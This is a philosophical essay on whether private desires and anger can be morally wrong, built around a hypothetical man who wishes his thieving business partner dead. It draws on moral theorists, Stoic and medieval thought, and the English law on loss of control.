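Portmore calls his theory attitudism. Leaving out its references to times, it holds that an act is obligatory if and only if, and because, every set of attitudes the person is permitted to have would certainly lead her to do it intentionally. A set of attitudes is permitted if it meets three conditions:

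1. She has the option of having it.
2. She has sufficient reason for each attitude in it.
3. Having the attitudes together breaks no rational requirement, such as the requirement not to intend to do something while believing that you won't do it.

In Portmore's example, Kwame has heart disease and severe chest pain, and he has nitroglycerin pills. He ought to believe that he needs a pill to survive, to want to survive, and to intend to take one. Portmore holds that Kwame ought to take a pill because he would take one if he had these attitudes.

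Portmore puts attitudes first because they respond to reasons directly, while actions do so only through attitudes. Suppose a doctor asks a patient who may have a spinal injury to wiggle her toes. If the injury prevents it, she has no duty to wiggle them, but she may still have a duty to intend to. This shows that there can be a duty to intend without a duty to act, but not that the first kind of duty explains the second. It seems more natural to say that Doyle ought not to intend to kill Pike because he ought not to kill him. Portmore could reply that the value of Pike's life is a reason against both, and that Doyle must respond to it in his attitudes before he can respond to it in his actions. People can accept that we have duties about attitudes without accepting that all other duties come from them.

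On Portmore's conditions, Doyle may be permitted to be angry, because the theft gives him sufficient reason. He is not permitted to want Pike dead, because a theft is not sufficient reason for that. The conditions have less force against the wish if he still has it three years later, after deciding that it was never justified. If reflection can't remove the wish, he may not have the option of being without it.

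### Whether indirect control is enough

Some philosophers defend duties to have certain attitudes by pointing to how people hold each other responsible. We expect our friends to care about us, and we blame them if they only behave as though they do. These philosophers conclude that our friends must have enough control over their attitudes to be responsible for them, and so can also be obliged to have them. Köglsperger rejects this argument in *Attitudinal Obligations and the Control Problem*, a 2025 conference paper followed by a 2026 journal article of the same title. She says that the control the argument's defenders describe is always indirect, and that indirect control supports only duties to do things that tend to produce the attitude. So if Doyle can get rid of his wish only by seeing a counsellor, his duty is to see one.

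This is close to Ross's conclusion, but Köglsperger leaves open that we have duties to have some attitudes. She thinks that people may be able to control some attitudes directly, and that we have to consider each attitude separately.

Her opponents can question whether the control they describe is always indirect. They could appeal to the control McHugh describes, in which people revise an attitude directly for reasons. If this is direct control, Köglsperger's approach allows that Doyle would have a duty to stop wanting Pike dead if he learned that the bank had made the transfers by mistake.

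A duty of this kind seems defensible, but it is narrower than the one Adams has in mind. It applies to Doyle while he thinks the theft is a reason for Pike to die, because he could realize that it isn't and so stop wanting Pike to die. If he realizes this and the wish remains, the duty no longer applies, though Adams would still say that he ought not to have the wish.

### Sher's lawless mind

In *A Wild West of the Mind*, George Sher (2021) argues that there are no duties about private states of mind, and that everyone is morally free to think anything at all, however cruel. His view covers beliefs, desires, emotions, fantasies and even intentions that a person has not begun to carry out. Most writers on freedom of mind worry about censorship and thought control, but Sher is concerned with the moral restrictions that people impose on themselves, according to the Freedom Center's *George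 Sher*.

*The Sheriff in Our Minds* (Director 2022) explains that Sher denies only that a purely private thought is ever morally wrong. Sher agrees that a thought can show a bad character, that a belief can be unjustified, and that people's motives affect how we should judge their actions. He could call Doyle vicious on the night when Doyle's wish passes, but could not say that Doyle had done anything forbidden.

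One of his arguments is that rules against thoughts, unlike rules against actions, have no clear boundaries. A rule against shooting someone applies from the decision to pull the trigger until the bullet hits. A rule against thinking about shooting someone would extend to many other thoughts, because people have little control over which thoughts lead to which. To be safe, a man might have to avoid remembering what his enemy had done to him, recalling films in which similar people get shot, or thinking about their next meeting while he was at the gun range. He could never let his mind wander. Under such a rule, Doyle could hardly explain the theft to his solicitor without risking a forbidden thought.

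Sher also argues that each mind is closed off from everyone else's. What happens in Doyle's mind can be completely different from what is happening around him, so his mind is almost a separate world. Sher calls the people in it "shadow people" and thinks nobody can have a moral obligation to them.

Director replies to the argument about boundaries that rules against actions also spread to other actions. If it is wrong for Smith to kill Jones, it may also be wrong for him to buy a gun. It may even be wrong for him to drive down Jones's street if doing so will fill him with uncontrollable rage. Director concedes that the problem may be worse for thoughts, but he considers this a difference of degree.

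Another reason to doubt that the argument rules out duties about desires is that thinking about the theft need not stir up Doyle's wish for Pike's death. One thought easily brings up another, so he may picture Pike dead, but he can do that without wanting it to happen. He could tell his solicitor every detail of the theft and go home wanting only his money back. If the subject does stir up the wish, he may need to be careful with the subject, but that is a duty to manage his mind, and it can be as limited as common sense requires.

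The idea of shadow people also suits fantasies better than desires. A clerk who daydreams about beating his manager in a sword fight may not want anything to happen to the real manager. But Doyle wants the real Pike to die, and nothing that happens to an imaginary Pike would satisfy that desire.

### The empty room

Director's next objection is that it makes no moral difference whether a thought stays in someone's head. In one case, Smith hates Jews and privately thinks that the Holocaust was justified. In another, he says so aloud in an empty room. Nobody will ever find out, and neither the thought nor the remark will make him behave any worse. Director sees no moral difference between the two cases. If Sher doesn't either, his view is really that nothing a person thinks or says is wrong as long as nobody knows about it.

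Director thinks this is false. He imagines Smith telling a vicious joke about the Holocaust with nobody there to hear it. He also imagines Smith voting for Hitler in 1933 because he hates Jews, knowing that his vote will not affect the result and that nobody will learn of it. Both acts seem wrong, though they harm nobody directly. Director explains this with a principle he calls Endorsement, under which it is prima facie wrong (wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrongness) to endorse morally wrong ideas or agents. Having an idea in mind is not the same as endorsing it, since a philosopher who writes about why rape is wrong has to think about rape but is not in favour of it.

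A defender of Sher could accept that the thought and the remark are alike and say that neither is wrong. The remark is repulsive, but it may only show what kind of man Smith is. The vote is a stronger example, perhaps because voting is a public act even when it is secret. Director also compares two men who behave equally well all their lives, one of whom is secretly a Nazi. The Nazi is clearly the worse man, but this does not show that he has broken a duty. Director says wrong mental acts best explain why he is worse. Hurka's theory explains it without any such duty, since it holds that loving what is evil is evil in itself.

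Even if Endorsement is true, it applies to fewer desires than beliefs. A person can want something without approving of it. On the first night, for example, Doyle's wish frightens him. He comes closer to endorsing it in the weeks when he enjoys the thought of Pike's death, and closer still if he decides that Pike deserves to die.

Director's last argument against Sher concerns actions motivated partly by private malice. If two men are boxing and one hits the other partly because he hates Jews, that is worse than the same punch from someone who only wants to win. Director argues that the hatred must therefore be wrong by itself, because something that isn't wrong can't make something else more wrong. But promising to meet a friend at the station isn't wrong, and the promise makes staying at home worse. Hatred might work in the same way, so Sher can accept that the punch is worse without accepting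 that private hatred is wrong.

### Harm that nobody feels

Director also argues that private thoughts can wrong people by harming them without their knowledge. Chris and Alastair live similar lives, but Chris's friends often think well of him, while Alastair's constantly fantasise about killing him gruesomely and stealing his money. They will never do it, they never mention it to each other, and Alastair never finds out. Director thinks that Alastair's life is going worse than Chris's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

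1. Something can harm a person without affecting how anything feels to him. The philosopher David Boonin gives the example of Bob, who wants a monogamous marriage and believes he has one, while his wife Carol regularly cheats on him.
2. It harms a person to frustrate certain reasonable desires of his.
3. Alastair reasonably wants his friends to think well of him, and their fantasies frustrate this desire.
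4. So the fantasies harm him.
5. Harming someone is prima facie wrong, so the fantasies are prima facie wrong if the friends could have avoided them.

The first step is plausible. Thomas Nagel argued similarly in "Death" (1970) that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that this unhappiness is not all that makes it bad. If Pike had learned at eighty of Doyle's wish, he would have been upset about something that had been true for years.

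The last step is weaker. People often harm each other without wronging each other, as when one applicant gets a job that another badly wanted. Director supports the step with the example of a man who watches his neighbour shower every day from his own house, without her ever knowing. The man surely wrongs her, but Director recognises that this may be because he violates her right to privacy. Director therefore returns to Alastair and says that it would be wrong for Alastair's friends to gossip about him, although he has no right that they shouldn't. But people who gossip about someone do something to his reputation, and in the original case the friends say nothing.

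Much also depends on which desires are reasonable. A snob may want everyone in the village to envy him, but the villagers do not wrong him by privately finding him ridiculous. Pike could not reasonably expect Doyle to like him after the theft, though he could more reasonably want Doyle not to wish him dead. But if Doyle wrongs Pike by wishing him dead, it is because Pike is entitled to a minimum of goodwill. Pike's frustrated desire explains little of the wrong, since Doyle would presumably wrong him just as much if Pike had never thought about Doyle's feelings.

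Director applies the argument only to voluntary thoughts, such as a fantasy that someone chooses to continue. He excuses intrusive thoughts and images that come to mind unchosen, partly because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder already feel too guilty about theirs. So even if the argument succeeds, it applies to the evenings Doyle spends enjoying his wish, but not to the wish when it first comes to him.

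### Thoughts that are too dangerous

Swenson (2023), in *Risky Thoughts*, argues that some private thoughts can also be wrong because they create too high a risk of harm. He believes that only avoidable acts and omissions can be wrong, so when he calls a thought wrong, he means that the thought was itself an avoidable act or that it came from an earlier mental act the person could have avoided.

Sher considers this kind of argument in his book and concludes that even the riskiest thoughts are permissible. He points out that some risks of acting wrongly are worth taking. Most people who feel contempt for a group, for example, are too principled or prudent to show it. He adds that however likely a thought makes a bad act, the person always decides whether to do it.

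Swenson does not think having the final say matters much. He imagines that Peter hides a gun in a restaurant bathroom, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Michael will find it and commit a murder. In a second version, there is the same chance that Peter himself will come back for the gun and commit the murder. Hiding the gun seems about equally wrong in both versions, though Peter has the final say only in the second. In a third version, Peter has to hide the gun either for a murderous automaton, with a 1 per cent chance of a murder, or for himself, with a 99 per cent chance. He should clearly hide it for the automaton. Swenson allows that someone might still give the final say a little weight, enough to matter if the chances were 80 and 85 per cent.

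He then describes states of mind that seem too dangerous to permit. One is the intention to kill somebody tomorrow, held by a person who nearly always does what he intends. Another comes from an essay by W. K. Clifford, in which a shipowner suppresses his doubts that his ship is seaworthy and so will probably send the sailors to their deaths. In a milder case, a professor has believed for years, without good evidence, that his students are spoiled brats, and often dwells on this before class. He may never insult them, but he will probably put less work into teaching them than he should.

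Sher's strongest answer is that policing one's thoughts costs too much. He compares thinking to a conversation, which is rarely any good if the speakers are afraid of saying something offensive. Swenson accepts the comparison but thinks that it helps him. Some remarks are wrong even in a free conversation, yet we are right to have free conversations and risk making them. In the same way, people can let their minds wander without constantly checking for forbidden thoughts. Swenson suggests three rules that would not require much vigilance:

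1. Don't deliberately entertain a thought that you know is too risky.
2. If you find yourself entertaining one, try to think about something else.
3. Every few weeks or so, consider whether your thoughts are falling into risky patterns, and whether anything short of constant vigilance would help.

This is a good reply to Sher's claim that morality must either leave thought alone or interfere with all of it, but it supports few conclusions about desires. Swenson's two extreme cases are an intention and a belief, and desires are usually less dangerous. Most of the people in Buss's study had had a murderous fantasy, but very few people ever kill anyone. On this argument, Doyle does wrong once he intends to shoot Pike, and perhaps in feeding his hatred for weeks, but not in having a wish that is gone by morning. If Pike had emigrated and Doyle had no means of finding him, even the weeks of hatred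 would be permissible as far as risk is concerned.

Coates (2023) argues in *A Defense of Weak Moralism* that valuing anything puts rational constraints on a person's private states of mind, whether or not those states are dangerous. For example, it would be odd for a woman who valued her garden to be secretly delighted by the thought of slugs eating it. Since we have reason to value what is morally valuable, we have reason to think and feel accordingly. That gives Doyle a reason not to want Pike dead, wherever Pike is. But a reason is not always a duty, so Sher could agree that the wish is irrational and still deny that it is forbidden.

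### Wronging people by what we think of them

Philosophers have recently debated whether a belief can wrong the person it is about. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder defend the idea in "Doxastic Wronging" (2019) ("doxastic" means "having to do with belief"). They imagine a man who has been sober for eight months after years of alcohol problems. At a reception, another guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has been drinking. He feels she owes him an apology for what she believes, although she has said nothing. In "The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (2019), Basu discusses the belief, based on a diner's race, that he will tip badly. She argues that a belief like this can wrong him even if statistics support it.

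The obvious objection is that people ought to believe what the evidence supports. The husband smelled of wine, and it is hard to see how his wife could wrong him by concluding that he had been drinking. Defenders of doxastic wronging often reply that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong somebody. Schroeder himself argues in "When Beliefs Wrong" (2018) that a belief wrongs someone when it falsely diminishes them. David Enoch and Levi Spectre reject the idea of doxastic wronging in "There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing".

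In "Rumination and Wronging" (2022), Catharine Saint-Croix argues that philosophers have neglected the role of attention, and that it helps to explain what goes wrong in the cases that interest Basu and Schroeder. Suppose a man knows that his friend once wet herself on a school trip. He can't be at fault for believing it, since it is true and he was there. But if he thinks of it with relish whenever she speaks, she might reasonably feel that he has treated her badly, even if he never shows it.

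Some of the debate about beliefs also applies to desires, but the objection about evidence does not. Evidence can oblige a person to believe something unwelcome, but it cannot oblige him to want it. Doyle's bank statements might force him to conclude that Pike is a thief, but they could not force him to want Pike dead. In this respect, the claim that desires can wrong people is easier to defend than the same claim about beliefs.

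Schroeder's answer is harder to apply to desires. A desire is neither true nor false, so it cannot itself falsely diminish anyone; at most, it can reflect a judgement that does. If Doyle wants Pike dead because he thinks Pike's life is worth less than the firm's money, that judgement is false and diminishes Pike. But if Doyle gives up that judgement and still wants Pike dead, he no longer holds a false judgement that could wrong Pike.

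Basu starts from the claim that people care what others think of them as well as how others treat them. They care at least as much about what others wish for them, since most people would rather their neighbours thought them stingy than wished them dead. But people care about many things that nobody owes them. A man may long for his sister-in-law to like him, and she does not wrong him if she can't. To show that Doyle wrongs Pike, we would have to show that people owe it to each other not to wish each other dead, even though they don't owe each other affection. Adams would readily accept that they owe each other this. Sher would say that Pike has a claim only on what Doyle does, and no example of a completely hidden wish seems likely to change his mind.

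The argument about attention carries over best, because dwelling on a desire is often something a person does and could stop doing. It can explain why Doyle wrongs Pike by spending his evenings enjoying the thought of Pike's death, even if he is in no danger of acting on the desire. It does not explain how he could wrong Pike in the first few minutes, when he had only read the accounts.

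## When murderous rage is at fault

In the first few minutes after reading the accounts, Doyle did more than wish Pike dead. He was in a rage, and a rage has several parts: he felt a jolt as he took in the figures, believed that Pike had wronged him, wanted to strike back, and had an urge to kill.

The jolt is hard to fault, because it is neither true nor false and Doyle could not have prevented it. His belief could be false, and he might be to blame for it if he added up the columns carelessly or had hoped for years to catch Pike out. His wish to strike back is reasonable if he wants to see Pike in court, but not if he wants to see Pike's children go hungry. The urge to kill needs its own defence, because Doyle could have had the rest of his rage without it.

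### Seneca's three movements

The Roman Stoic philosopher Seneca, in *To Novatus on Anger*, written in the first century AD, divides the growth of anger into three movements:

1. The first is involuntary. It prepares the way for anger but is not yet anger.
2. The second includes an act of will. The person accepts that it is right for him to take revenge because someone has injured him, or right that the other person should be punished.
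3. The third is beyond control. The person now wants revenge whether or not it is right.

Seneca compares the first movement to shivering under cold water or feeling dizzy at the edge of a cliff. Even the wisest people have such reactions, and reasoning cannot stop them, though practice may weaken them. People feel something similar when they read about crimes committed long ago. A brave soldier may turn pale as he puts on his armour, but this does not show that he is a coward.

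Seneca thinks the fault begins when the mind assents. Anger aims at revenge, and in his view nobody can aim at revenge without agreeing to it. He describes a man who believes he has been injured and wants vengeance, but who thinks of a reason against it and calms down at once. Seneca does not call this anger. So on the night when Doyle's wish to kill someone passes within minutes, Seneca would say that Doyle was not angry.

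Readers disagree about whether anger proper is the second movement or the third, since Seneca describes it both as an impulse the mind has approved and as something that sweeps reason away. On either reading, Seneca can blame a man who can no longer stop himself, because he could have refused assent earlier. This kind of tracing covers minutes instead of decades, so it avoids the difficulty about what a young man could have foreseen. But it requires a moment at which Doyle could have refused. If Doyle saw the figures and thought "he deserves to die" in the same instant, it is hard to say whether he had assented or was still feeling the jolt.

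Seneca condemns all anger, including anger at real crimes. He argues that a wise man would meet misers and criminals every time he left the house. If he were equally angry at all of them he would be unjust, and if he matched his anger to each offence he would be angry all day. Some object that nobody can get rid of anger altogether. Seneca replies that people have taught themselves to walk tightropes and go without sleep for much less reward.

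These arguments show that a life full of anger would be miserable, but not that Doyle is making a mistake when he gets angry with the one friend who has robbed him. Hume was more forgiving of anger than Seneca. In *Virtuous and Vicious Anger*, Bommarito quotes Hume's view that anger and hatred are part of human nature, and that not all angry passions are vicious.

### Fitting anger and morally good anger

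In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named the mistake of confusing these questions. A person commits the fallacy if she infers that an emotion is unfitting from the claim that it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. One of their examples is a widowed parent whose grief will harm the children. Perhaps the parent ought not to grieve, but it does not follow that the death was not sad. Similarly, Doyle's anger could fit what Pike did even if his temper is frightening his children. D'Arms and Jacobson hold the same view in their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*.

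Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, suggests several conditions that anger must meet to be apt, which is her word for fitting:

1. The thing the person is angry about really is a moral violation.
2. She knows about it.
3. It is what makes her angry.
4. Her anger is in proportion to it.

Doyle would fail the third condition if he were angry with Pike about everything and the theft were just the latest occasion for it. Srinivasan illustrates the fourth with someone who learns that a friend only pretended to like a meal she cooked, and stays furious for the rest of her life.

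D'Arms and Jacobson make a similar point about proportion by distinguishing an emotion's shape from its size. IAI's *Anger is not a guide to truth or morality* applies these terms to a driver who is so angry at being cut off that he tries to run the other car off the road. His anger has the right shape, because the other driver was reckless, but it is much too big.

The size of anger is harder to explain than its shape. If fitting anger is just anger that represents things accurately, anger of the wrong size should represent something inaccurately. But Clarke and Rawling argue in *True Blame* that two instances of a blaming emotion can differ in size without differing in the representations that philosophers usually attribute to them. For example, Doyle and his calmer sister might both see the theft as a serious betrayal, while Doyle is ten times as angry. Either his anger represents something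 that hers doesn't, or accuracy isn't enough to make anger fitting.

Some philosophers think D'Arms and Jacobson separate fit from morality too sharply. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, accepts the distinction when the moral objection to an emotion concerns its consequences or a duty. But on an Aristotelian view, being virtuous includes seeing and feeling things accurately. So if a virtuous person would feel an emotion, the emotion is accurate, though not because she is virtuous.

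Yao also shows how a person's faults can be evidence about whether her emotions fit. In an example from Iris Murdoch, a woman who despises her daughter-in-law reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Similarly, if Doyle knows that he has always envied Pike's ease with customers, he has a reason to go through the accounts again before trusting his anger.

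The two sides also read moral criticism of anger differently. Gabriele Taylor considered the idea that anger is never justified because it is wrong to care so much about what one is owed. D'Arms and Jacobson call this a fallacy. Yao suggests a better reading, that what others owe us is not really important, so anyone who gets angry about it overestimates its value. A Stoic could say this about Doyle, since Stoics did not count the loss of money as an evil. This would be a coherent reason to call his anger unfitting, but few people would accept it about a firm that took twelve years to build.

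### Anger and payback

A different argument against anger is that it always includes a wish to make somebody suffer. Aristotle and the Stoics thought so, and Martha Nussbaum defends a version of the claim in "Anger and Forgiveness" (2016). In a review of the book, also titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, Thomason explains that Nussbaum thinks an angry person may want either of two things, both bad. He may want payback, which is irrational because hurting the offender does not undo the injury, or he may want to restore his own status by bringing the offender down, which Nussbaum considers narcissistic.

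Nussbaum allows one rare exception, which she calls Transition-Anger. Its whole content is that something outrageous has happened and somebody must do something about it. Doyle's anger would be of this kind if he wanted only to recover the money and stop Pike from robbing anyone else.

Srinivasan doubts that the exception is rare. She suggests that what anger involves may have changed over time, and cites Myles Burnyeat's view that anger without a desire for revenge became common as Christianity weakened the old code of honour. When a friend betrays her, Srinivasan may want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused, and to feel pain at recognising it. She does not want the friend to break a leg or fall ill.

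Myisha Cherry separates anger from revenge in both directions. Cherry (2023), in *Feeling Revengeful*, describes five features that typical cases of feeling revengeful combine in different ways:

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Plans | Intending or wanting the offender to suffer, and to know why |
| Powers | Wanting the harm as a means of righting a wrong or gaining recognition |
| Passions | Hatred, resentment, moral disgust, hurt feelings and similar emotions |
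| Pleasures | Enjoying the thought of revenge, or its success |
| Products | Wanting relief, closure or escape through revenge |

Anger is only one of the possible passions, so a person can feel revengeful without it. Doyle might one day calmly plan Pike's ruin just to stop thinking about him. A person can also be angry without any of the other four features, and in Cherry's view such a person is not revengeful.

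In "The Case for Rage" (2021), Cherry distinguishes five kinds of anger at racial injustice and defends one of them, which she names Lordean rage after the poet Audre Lorde. Lordean rage aims to change racist beliefs and policies and seeks justice for everybody. Silva, in *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'*, is sympathetic but asks why anger that aims at revenge could never be morally justified, given that Cherry thinks violence is sometimes permissible. The question matters for Doyle's urge to kill, which falls outside Cherry's defence of Lordean rage because it has no constructive aim.

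Even if anger does not require a wish for revenge, it may do more harm than good. Srinivasan is willing to assume that it usually does, but she argues that the harm does not make anger unfitting, and that telling angry people to think of the consequences can insult them further. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more" has given his partner another reason to be angry. Srinivasan also compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knew all about an injustice and behaved perfectly but felt nothing would have done nothing wrong, though Srinivasan thinks that person would lack something.

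*Aptness Isn't Enough* (Paytas, 2022) grants that an accurate view of wrongdoing is rational on the face of it, but denies that this is a good enough reason to keep our anger. One could add that Doyle might appreciate through sorrow how badly Pike has treated him, and that sorrow would be less likely to end in a killing. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2025), an interview about Srinivasan's paper, Srinivasan and Law return to her challenge to people who object that anger is counterproductive.

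Srinivasan and Cherry make a good case that Doyle can be angry without wanting to hurt Pike. But they defend anger by separating it from the wish for revenge, so they don't defend a man who has that wish. Nussbaum's objection to payback still applies to him, since killing Pike would not bring back the money.

The wish also conflicts with a desire that Srinivasan thinks many angry people have, which is for the wrongdoer to understand what he has done and be sorry for it. If Doyle wants this from Pike, he needs Pike alive. At best, Pike would understand for a few seconds before Doyle fired. Cherry discusses a similar point by Alice MacLachlan, who holds that an avenger addresses his victim, and so treats him as a person, but does it to end the conversation.

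### Whether a just grievance can make the wish to kill fitting

Even if great wrongs deserve great anger, it doesn't follow that they deserve a wish to kill. The size of someone's anger can mean how strongly he feels it or how much harm he wants it to lead to, and these can vary separately. A mother whose son has been murdered may be as angry as anyone could be and want only a conviction. A gangster may order a man's death over a small debt with hardly any feeling.

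Fitting anger cannot by itself make a wish to kill fitting. The wish presents the other person's death as good or called for, and whether his death is either depends on what he did and what anyone can deserve for doing it. As Portmore's conditions imply, a theft can be reason enough for anger but not for wanting the thief dead.

Suppose Pike had murdered Doyle's daughter. People who believe that murderers deserve to die could then say that Doyle's wish for Pike's death was fitting. Jeffrie Murphy, whom Cherry quotes, describes a kind of hatred in which a victim wants an unrepentant and flourishing wrongdoer to suffer so as to restore a moral balance. People who think that nobody deserves death would disagree, but they would be disagreeing about punishment, not about how angry Doyle should be.

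Wanting Pike to die is also different from wanting to kill him. Adam Smith observed that a resentful person wants the offender punished "by our means", and for the particular injury he did to us. Even if Pike deserved to die, it would not follow that Doyle should be the one to kill him. A supporter of the death penalty can consistently think the father's wish for an execution is fitting but his wish to carry it out himself with a shotgun is not.

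### From provocation to loss of control

Judges and juries do not try people for being angry, but when an angry person has killed, they have to decide how much the anger matters. For centuries English law allowed provocation to reduce murder to manslaughter. In 1707 Chief Justice Holt listed the kinds of provocation that were serious enough, including being assaulted, seeing a friend attacked, and finding another man in bed with one's wife.

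Later judges put more weight on the killer's state of mind. In *R v Duffy* (1949), Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that provocation had to cause a "sudden and temporary loss of self-control". The Homicide Act 1957 then left juries to decide whether what was done or said was enough to make a reasonable man do as the defendant did.

Two cases show how the provocation defence could go wrong. In *R v Doughty* (1986), a father had killed his baby son, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury should have been allowed to treat the baby's crying as provocation, although a baby wrongs nobody by crying. Kiranjit Ahluwalia endured ten years of violence from her husband before she set fire to his bed as he slept. Her provocation argument failed on appeal in 1992, largely because the defence required a sudden loss of control, though the court ordered a retrial on the ground of diminished responsibility.

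Parliament replaced provocation with a new defence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Section 56 abolishes the old one, and sections 54 and 55 set out the conditions of the new one:

1. *Loss of self-control.* The killing must have resulted from it, but it need not have been sudden.
2. *A qualifying trigger.* The defendant must have lost control because he feared serious violence from the victim, or because of things done or said, or for both reasons. Things done or said count only if they amounted to circumstances of an extremely grave character and gave him a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged.
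3. *An ordinary person's reaction.* Someone of the defendant's sex and age, with a normal degree of tolerance and self-restraint and in his circumstances, might have reacted in the same or a similar way.

The defence is not available to anyone who acted in a "considered desire for revenge". A defendant cannot rely on a trigger that he incited to give himself an excuse for violence, and the court must disregard the fact that something done or said was sexual infidelity. If there is enough evidence for a jury reasonably to conclude that the defence might apply, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the defence succeeds, the defendant is guilty of manslaughter, for which the judge can choose the sentence, instead of murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence.

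Doyle's defence would probably fail. If he hit Pike with a spanner the moment he understood the accounts, he might well have lost control. The theft is less likely to have been grave enough, since the Court of Appeal said in *R v Dawes* (2013) that even the end of a relationship will not normally be grave enough. The defence under the Act also depends on what an ordinary person might do, and although fantasies of killing are common, very few people would kill a thief. If Doyle instead spent a week learning Pike's route home, he would have acted from a considered desire for revenge.

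### Excuse or justification

J. L. Austin noticed in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) that a plea of provocation is ambiguous. The killer may mean that he was not fully in charge of himself, which is an excuse. Or he may mean that the victim had treated him so badly that he was entitled to hit back, which is a justification.

Dan Kahan and Nussbaum describe a related contrast in "Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law" (1996). On a mechanistic view, emotions are forces that can overwhelm people, so a killer is judged by how powerful his rage was. They prefer an evaluative view, on which emotions express judgements about what is important and the killer is judged by whether he was right to be so angry.

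The 2009 Act requires both a loss of control and a serious grievance. A man who loses control over a trivial insult has no defence, however strong his rage, and neither does a man with a terrible grievance who kills while fully in control. On the most natural reading, the defence partly excuses the killer, only if his anger was justified, but does not partly justify the killing. Pike would be entitled to defend himself against Doyle, and nobody would be entitled to help Doyle kill Pike.

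Seneca would find this lenient. The killer who loses control has reached something like the third movement, which Seneca considers the worst, yet under the Act his loss of control is a reason to convict him of a lesser crime. A defender of the Act can reply that a killer who was provoked beyond what most people could bear has shown less about his character than one who killed for money.

The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended in 2006 that Parliament drop the defence's requirement that the killer lost control. The requirement suits people who suddenly lose their temper, who are more often men, better than abused women who kill out of fear after waiting until it is safe. Parliament kept the requirement but no longer required the loss of control to be sudden, which helps some of these women but not those who stayed in control throughout.

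Parliament excluded infidelity as a trigger to stop jealous men from blaming the women they killed. But in *R v Clinton* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that a jury may still consider infidelity as context if there is another trigger. Jurors therefore don't have to judge a quarrel while ignoring part of it, although they can now consider some of what Parliament meant to exclude.

In "Provocation and Responsibility" (1992), Jeremy Horder argued for abolishing the provocation defence, because even justified anger does not justify wanting to retaliate with lethal violence. The distinction between strong anger and a wish to kill partly supports him. If a jury finds that Doyle was justified in feeling wronged, it does not follow that his wish to kill was justified. But Horder's argument works better against treating provocation as a justification than as an excuse, since people can deserve some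 leniency for a reaction that was not justified at all.

### Three versions of Doyle's rage

Suppose first that Pike did take the money, and that Doyle is furious but wants only to get it back, to hear Pike admit what he did, and to see him prosecuted. His anger is fitting and shows no vice. It may even be to his credit, since a man who felt nothing on learning that his friend had betrayed him would seem to care too little about the friendship. Seneca would still tell Doyle to get rid of his anger. That may be good advice if the anger keeps him awake or makes him shout at his bricklayers, but he would then have a practical problem rather than a moral fault.

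In the original story, Pike is guilty but Doyle wants him dead. Doyle's anger and his wish to kill should be judged separately. He is right that Pike has seriously wronged him, and it would be unfair to tell him that he has no right to be angry. But his wish to kill is unfitting from the start, because no theft calls for a death. How badly the wish reflects on him depends on how he responds to it. It shows little about him if it comes with the jolt and he rejects it as soon as he can think. If he goes on to decide that Pike deserves to die, he has given the wish the kind of assent that Seneca condemns, and his real grievance does not excuse him.

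In the last version, the bank made the transfers by mistake and Pike took nothing, so Doyle's anger is groundless. If the statements would have misled any careful reader, he is not to blame for being angry. Srinivasan describes anger of this kind as excused but inapt. Yao also does not infer that an emotion is vicious merely because it is inaccurate. But if Doyle had envied Pike for years and seized on the figures without checking them, his anger would be the unjust kind that Adams counts as a fault even in someone who says nothing.

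An honest mistake excuses the anger more than the wish to kill. Doyle mistakenly believed that Pike was a thief, but it would not have been right to want Pike dead even if he had been one. When the bank rings to explain, Doyle can defend his anger by saying that anyone would have felt it, but the statements did not mislead him into thinking that a thief should die.

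## The steps from desire to deed and what acting adds

Theologians who wrote about sin usually began with the first stirring of a desire and asked at which step a person starts to do wrong, whereas a jury begins with a killing and looks back to the state of mind that led to it.

### Suggestion, pleasure and consent

Augustine gave an influential answer in the 390s, in a commentary on the Sermon on the Mount that CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, publishes in English. Jesus says in the sermon that a man who looks at a woman to lust after her has already committed adultery in his heart. Augustine points out that Jesus does not say this of everyone who feels lust. In his view, Jesus means a man who looks with that aim and would satisfy his desire if he had the chance. A complete sin, according to Augustine, involves three things:

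1. *Suggestion.* Something comes to mind through memory or the senses.
2. *Pleasure.* The person enjoys the thought of it.
3. *Consent.* The person accepts the desire instead of using reason to hold it back.

In Augustine's account, someone who is fasting may see food and feel a pleasant stir of appetite, but the sin is complete only when he consents, even if only God knows of it. These stages resemble Seneca's three movements of anger, except that Augustine's last stage is a decision and Seneca's is a loss of control.

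Augustine still thinks acting makes things worse. He distinguishes sins of the heart, of deed and of habit, and compares them to three dead people whom Jesus raised: a girl still in her house, a young man already outside the gate, and Lazarus in his tomb. Acting on a desire seems to satisfy it, but the next suggestion brings greater pleasure, and repeated acts form a habit that is very hard to break.

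Peter Abelard thought that the deed adds nothing to the sin. In *On Sin*, an extract from his twelfth-century *Ethics*, he argues that an action has no goodness of its own. If a man does the same thing twice, first with a good intention and then with a bad one, his action is good the first time and bad the second. Abelard compares the action to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which stops being true when Socrates gets up, though the sentence itself hasn't changed.

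Stanford University's *Peter Abelard* explains that, for Abelard, a person sins by consenting to an evil action in contempt of God. He consents when he is ready to do it if he gets the chance. In the *Ethics*, Abelard imagines two men who intend to build houses for the poor, one of whom is robbed of his money before he can start. Abelard thinks both deserve the same credit, since otherwise being rich could make people morally better. By the same reasoning, Doyle is as guilty when he is ready to shoot Pike as he would be after shooting him.

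Augustine's point about habit does not refute this, because Abelard could agree that killing someone makes a man readier to kill again and still deny that it makes his original consent any guiltier. A more awkward consequence of Abelard's view is that people who persecuted the martyrs in the sincere belief that this pleased God did not sin by doing so. Abelard himself raises the objection that Jesus asked God to forgive the people who crucified him, though there seems to be nothing to forgive if they were not at fault.

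### Whether an unchosen desire is already a sin

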